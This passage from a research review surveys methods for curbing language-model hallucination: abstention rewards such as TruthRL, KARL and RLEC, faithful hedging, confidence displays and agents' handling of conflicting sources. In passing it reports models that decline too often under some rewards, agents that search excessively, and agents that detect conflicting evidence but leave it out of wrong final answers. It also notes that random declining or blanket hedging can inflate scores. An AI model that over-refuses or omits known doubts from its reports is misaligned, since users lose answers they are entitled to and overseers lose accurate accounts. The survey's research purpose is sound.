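The reward for answering also depends on confidence *c*, the average probability of the answer's tokens. A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −1 − 0.5*c*². An error made with 90% confidence therefore earns −1.41, compared with −1.05 at 30% confidence.

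### The results compared

Each cell shows the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. "Prompt only" is the model before reinforcement learning, told that it may say "I don't know". The *CalibraRL* figures are calculated from its published scores.

| Method, model | Questions | Prompt only | Plain reward | TruthRL's reward | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
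| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 | – |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG with documents | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | – |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B | NQ (familiar) | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 |
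| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC (school science) | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B | NQ (familiar) | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 / 17.0 | 64.2 / 35.8 / 0 | 39.2 / 8.6 / 52.2 | 51.7 / 17.4 / 30.9 |
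| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B | BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |
| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B | ARC | 88.0 / 11.1 / 0.9 | 87.6 / 12.4 / 0 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 / 2.3 |
| REIN, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (familiar) | 78.9 / 12.0 / 9.1 | 86.4 / 13.6 / 0 | 80.6 / 12.1 / 7.3 | 85.0 / 8.8 / 6.2 |
| REIN, Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 38.7 / 32.8 / 28.5 | 49.7 / 50.3 / 0 | 48.7 / 36.3 / 15.0 | 50.9 / 32.6 / 16.5 |
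| CalibraRL, Llama 3 8B | NQ with documents | 27.5 / 36.6 / 36.0 | 49.5 / 50.5 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 19.4 / 46.9 | 26.5 / 12.1 / 61.4 |
| CalibraRL, Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA with documents | 57.8 / 25.5 / 16.7 | 74.8 / 25.2 / 0 | 59.7 / 19.2 / 21.1 | 63.2 / 15.4 / 21.4 |

Gao and colleagues say that KARL turns wrong answers into abstentions "without sacrificing accuracy". This is roughly true compared with the prompt alone. Accuracy rises in four of the eight rows and falls by at most 3.7 points in the other four, while errors fall in all eight. On NQ, Llama's error rate falls by 38.6 points and its accuracy rises by 4.0 points, a gain that declining more often could not produce on its own.

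The plain reward is a tougher baseline because it shows what the same model can learn to answer. KARL gets fewer right answers than the plain reward in every row. On average, it loses 9 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 19 wrong ones. Most users would accept that, but it is a real loss, and the second stage accounts for much of it. When Llama was trained only in the first stage, it got 50.6% of NQ questions right and 31.4% wrong. Compared with first-stage training alone, KARL's usual split between the stages lost 7.0 right answers per hundred questions on TriviaQA and avoided only 5.9 wrong ones.

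The score that Gao and colleagues use to rank methods hides some of this cost. With *T*, *U* and *F* as the shares of right, declined and wrong answers, it is

(1 − *U*)(1 − *F*) + *U* × *T*

Declining at random can raise this score. On NQ, Llama trained with the plain reward scores 56.3, but it would score 61.1 if it declined a random 22% of the questions. That is higher than the 59.8 for TruthRL's reward but lower than KARL's 66.8.

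To compare how well KARL and TruthRL separate right answers from wrong ones, we can treat each as a filter on the plain-reward model's answers and assume bell-shaped confidence scores. For Llama, KARL's AUROC is almost the same as TruthRL's on NQ (0.76 and 0.75) and TriviaQA (0.86 and 0.85), but clearly higher on BioASQ (0.89 and 0.84) and ARC (0.87 and 0.75). For Qwen, KARL's AUROC is lower on every dataset except ARC. KARL therefore gets more answers right than TruthRL largely because it answers more often, which is still an improvement where TruthRL's reward has made the model decline too much. With *L* = 1, the penalty TruthRL trains for, KARL has the higher net score in seven of the eight rows.

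TruthRL's own results are better than these comparisons suggest. On CRAG without documents, it loses 4 right answers compared with the plain reward and avoids 41 wrong ones. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, using CRAG with documents. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 lost 1.1 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 7.5 wrong ones. Raising it again to 0.5 lost another 6.1 right answers and avoided only 3.6 more wrong ones. The first increase is a good trade, but the second is worthwhile only if an error does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

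*CalibraRL* improves on TruthRL's reward mainly with Qwen. On TriviaQA, the two decline equally often, but *CalibraRL*'s share of right answers is 3.5 points higher and its share of wrong answers is 3.8 points lower. With Llama on NQ, it gives 7 fewer wrong answers but also 7 fewer right ones, so it mostly declines more. Averaged over three datasets, Llama's net score is 21.8 with *CalibraRL* and 21.9 with TruthRL's reward. *CalibraRL*'s net score was 3 to 5 points lower when training started from a model that had already been through R-Tuning, so the effects of outdated labels seem to linger.

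REIN has the most favourable trade-off. On MATH it gets slightly more questions right than the plain reward, and its share of wrong answers is 18 points lower. Huang and colleagues also provide unusually direct evidence that the model declines selectively. On four benchmarks, it declined on 210 of 747 wrong draft answers but only 33 of 2,454 right ones.

However, these are mathematics and commonsense questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, having a finished answer to judge helped less with factual recall. The 58–72% reduction that REIN reports as a drop in hallucination is a drop in how often the model endorses its own wrong drafts. The paper also gives identical base-model scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on all four benchmarks. This is presumably a copying error, but it is a reason to wait for a replication.

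### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

All of these methods fix the penalty for an error during training, so uses with different tolerances for error would need different models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model that adjusts to a risk threshold in the prompt. Its method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, varied the threshold from question to question and set the penalty to match, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold.

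He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division cancelled out the size of the penalty. A prompt that asked for 90% confidence produced the same advantages as one that asked for 10%.

Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group average but doesn't divide. Without the division, questions with high thresholds would dominate training, because an error at a threshold of 90% loses 9 points. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)^*b*, where *t* is the stated threshold and *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than refusing. By the end of training, a right answer scores 1 −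 *t*, a wrong one −*t* and a refusal 0.

This worked on Qwen3 4B, which declined about 19% of questions at a stated threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. At the higher threshold, it gave roughly 14 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Declining the same number of additional questions at random would have removed about 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The averages mix mathematics with factual recall, so they don't show how well the model follows a threshold on facts alone.

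Models can follow a threshold to some extent without this training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a decision rule to Gemma 27B's choices under different stated thresholds. Raising the threshold by 10 points had the same effect as lowering the model's confidence by about 15, so Gemma responded to the instruction but gave its own confidence too little weight. RLEC makes this control trainable. It lets a user choose how to balance avoiding errors against getting right answers, which is useful even if the trade-off itself stays the same.

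### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used 7- or 8-billion-parameter models released in 2024. He and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, and Wei and colleagues trained models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. On CRAG, the 70B model's errors fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, while its accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.9%. GPT-5 got 67.0% right and 24.7% wrong on the same questions. The 70B result is encouraging, but the gain is smaller than for the 8B model, which made more errors to begin with.

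Large developers are interested in such training. Researchers at Meta co-wrote TruthRL, and researchers at ByteDance co-wrote the RLEC paper, though both papers report experiments on open-weight models, not commercial chatbots. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the three outcomes in the same order as TruthRL's rewards, but the ranking doesn't show what reward OpenAI uses in training, or whether such a reward explains the lower hallucination rate of a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

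## Expressing doubt or searching instead of declining

All the methods described so far make a model choose between answering and declining. A model can also answer while admitting that it may be wrong, or it can look the answer up. Yona and colleagues argue for admitting doubt. In their simulation, a model had to discard half of its right answers to remove most of its errors. They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and having the model hedge each answer in proportion to its own uncertainty.

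Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence each, so 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Its confidence is the same for all of them, so it can't decline only the wrong ones. Declining all 100 would remove the 40 wrong answers but also the 60 right ones, while hedging would keep them all and mark each one as doubtful.

Hedging also lets each reader decide how much risk to accept. With a hedge that conveys about 60% confidence, a quiz player can use the answer and a nurse can check it first.

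Changing the definition of hallucination doesn't remove the 40 false statements. It's reasonable not to count a guess as a hallucination when the model doesn't present it as fact. But under this definition, a developer could eliminate hallucination by adding "possibly" to every sentence. Researchers still need to publish the number of wrong answers and show that the hedges help readers tell which answers to doubt.

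### Matching words to confidence

Yona and colleagues call their goal faithful uncertainty, which means that a model's wording matches how consistently it would repeat the answer. They measure the model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question many times:

confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict it

An answer's decisiveness is the probability of being right that a reader would infer from the wording alone. The faithfulness of a response is then

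1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over the claims it makes. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai all contradict one another, so its confidence in each was close to zero. It stated them as plain dates, so their faithfulness was close to zero too.

A faithful answer can still be false. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time, and by this measure it should then state the myth without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them. Faithfulness is a more attainable goal because the model's expressed confidence has to match its own behaviour, not the facts. But the benefit is limited, since models give some of their wrong answers with high certainty, as Simhi and colleagues found.

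Good calibration doesn't guarantee faithful wording either. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives 50 answers, each with 70% confidence, and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", readers can't tell that 15 are wrong.

### What prompts and fine-tuning achieve

Researchers usually sort answers into ten bands by confidence and average the faithfulness across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged 0.36–0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, they averaged 0.50–0.62, and no single wording was best for all models. The paper's own method, in which a language model writes prompts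 that tell another model to reflect on its confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and estimated the confidence in each answer from how often the others contradicted it. They then added a phrase to match that confidence, such as "very likely" for 80–90% or "possible" for 40–55%. They fine-tuned the model on these hedged answers, so it needs to generate only one answer when in use. The table shows faithfulness on PopQA. The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical model whose answers are spread across all ten confidence bands.

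| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge woven into the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| "Possible" added to every answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gains carried over to TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.77 and 0.76. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, much less than with most refusal training.

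The last row shows a weakness in the score, which rewards a model for hedging every answer equally. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, the figure Yona and colleagues give for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but a model that always hedges can score higher. If it rates every answer at 50%, the gap between wording and confidence ranges from 0 to 50 points and averages 25, for a score of 0.75. Yet a reader learns nothing from a hedge that comes with every answer, and Yona and colleagues themselves warn against uniform hedging.

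The fine-tuned models learned to vary their hedges from question to question. OLMo 2 13B called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* but "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. However, the score alone can't show how selectively the models hedged. The same doubt applies to the prompts in *MetaFaith*, where the best PopQA score with a simple prompt was 0.72. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between decisiveness and confidence for most models, which suggests that some of the improvement came from hedging more often, not more selectively. Measuring the AUROC of the hedges would show how selective they were.

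Hedging also makes little sense for the least certain answers, where "I don't know" would be clearer. The phrase list that Eikema and colleagues used turns any confidence below 10% into "impossible", so DeepSeek would have had to reply that Kalai couldn't possibly have been born on 3 July.

### Whether different hedges mean different things

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, and readers could then learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

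The averages were close together. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5 and at most 29% for any model. If Gemini's averages had a mean of 80% confidence, they would typically differ from it by about 6 points. Confidence in individual sentences, however, generally ranged from 0 to 100%.

Each model's phrases ranked in a fairly similar order across sets of questions, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which words it uses to do so.

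A prompt telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made their hedges even less distinct. The relative spread fell from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and also fell for the three other models tested. Such prompts are known to raise faithfulness scores, so this result is further evidence that part of the rise comes from indiscriminate hedging.

### How readers respond

Users may prefer confident answers. DeVilling argues that training on human ratings makes models overconfident because raters favour fluent, complete answers over admissions of doubt, though the essay offers no new data. Yona and colleagues reply that hedging needn't be intrusive, because a model can flag one date or line of code as uncertain and state the rest plainly, and creative writing doesn't need hedges. Careful hedging doesn't have to put people off, since human judges in *MetaFaith* preferred the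 method's responses to the baseline's 83% of the time.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing people a model's uncertainty helps them make better decisions. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with prepared GPT-4o-mini answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Participants could check the answers through links or a web search before deciding.

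None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 66% without confidence information and 62–65% with it. Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose both when the model was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%), so people trusted the model more without getting better at spotting its errors.

Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. But their checking was probably better targeted, because they searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%). The group without scores showed no significant difference between the two cases.

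This result is discouraging for existing confidence displays, but the experiment didn't test faithful hedging. The scores came from the model and its token probabilities, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with reliable scores. High confidence scores on wrong answers can't help people make better decisions. The experiment also used numbers and shading instead of words. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Words can clearly influence readers, but not always helpfully. ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts made people believe false headlines more.

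### Reworking the doubtful answers

A system can also act on doubt itself instead of leaving that to the reader. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling*, trained a fast model to label each answer "sure" or "unsure". The system accepts the sure answers and passes the unsure ones to a slower model, which reasons step by step and then keeps, corrects or deletes them. The training aims for this order of preference:

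right and sure > right and unsure > wrong and unsure > wrong and sure

To create the labels, the researchers had the model answer training questions, then marked its correct answers "sure" and its incorrect ones "unsure". They left the errors uncorrected so that the model would learn to judge its answers without learning new ones. They then trained the model further, rewarding responses that followed the preferred order.

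Their task was to extract what a customer wants from a conversation, such as the area and price range of a hotel. On MultiWOZ, a collection of such conversations, the trained Llama 3 8B marked 28% of its entries "unsure", and 94% of its "sure" entries were right. The original model, which was only prompted for labels, marked 87% "unsure", and 86% of the rest were right. After the slower model reworked the trained model's "unsure" entries, every detail was right in 56% of cases, compared with 36% when it reworked all of the original model's entries.

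Part of that gain may come from learning the task. On another collection, SGD, training raised the share of required details the model found from 29% to 83%, although that figure includes credit for unsure entries that were only partly right. Better labels alone can't explain an increase that large. Zheng and colleagues also tried models already trained on the task and report that their method still performed better.

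In these conversations, the slower model can find the answer by rereading the text, but it has no text to reread when asked for a computer scientist's birthday. A slower second attempt could still help it recall some answers, given how much written reasoning improved recall in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

### When to search

For facts the model never stored, the natural response to doubt is to search. Yona and colleagues argue that search makes a model's awareness of its limits more important, because the model has to decide when to search and whether to rely on the results.

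The decision to search can use the same scoring as the decision to answer. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right from memory, *r* its chance after a search, and *c* the cost of searching in points. With a penalty of *L* for an error, searching is worthwhile when

(*r* − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *c*

If a search gives the right answer 90% of the time and lowers the score by 0.2 points, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 80% at *L* = 1, or below 85% at *L* = 3.

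A model that misjudges its own knowledge also does less harm if it can search. An unnecessary search only delays the answer a little, whereas wrongly declining a question deprives the user of a right answer. An imperfect confidence signal is therefore more useful for deciding when to search than when to decline, provided the search results are reliable.

Current systems search too little in some cases and too much in others. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture without searching, while Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which agents, models that use tools over many steps, searched far more than they needed to. Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, so an agent that looks everything up can score as well as one that searches only when necessary.

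### Which source to believe

A search can also turn up information that contradicts the model's memory or other search results. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested how agents handle such conflicts. Every agent's accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower when it was given two passages that disagreed than when it was given passages that agreed. The GPT-5 agent's accuracy fell from 58% to 3%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which often required an exact match with one answer and so could penalise an agent for reporting both versions.

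The researchers also gave agents longer research tasks on which the underlying model had a confident but wrong belief. They measured how often agents that gave a wrong final answer expressed any doubt about it. Across combinations of agent and benchmark, the fitted rate fell from about 38% where accuracy was lowest to under 10% where it was highest. On one benchmark, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was very good at noticing conflicts as it worked, but its wrong final answers often didn't mention them.

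This doesn't prove that accuracy makes agents less likely to express doubt. The study had only five pairings of agent and model, and the questions that a strong agent gets wrong may have especially misleading evidence. But it shows that an agent can detect a conflict and still leave it out of the answer, much as smaller models have signals of ignorance that they don't use.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many steps of research, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted doubt rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Wrong answers given without any admission of doubt therefore fell from roughly 69 to 30 per hundred questions, at a cost of about 7 right answers. (These are approximate because MoNaCo gives partial credit for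 numbers that are nearly right.)

Under the definition Yona and colleagues propose, the instruction more than halved GPT-5's hallucinations, and many users would accept the loss of accuracy. However, the measure of admitted doubt covers only wrong answers, so an agent that expressed doubt about everything would score 100%. Without knowing how often GPT-5 expressed doubt about its right answers, nobody can tell whether the instruction made it better at recognising its errors or just more hesitant.
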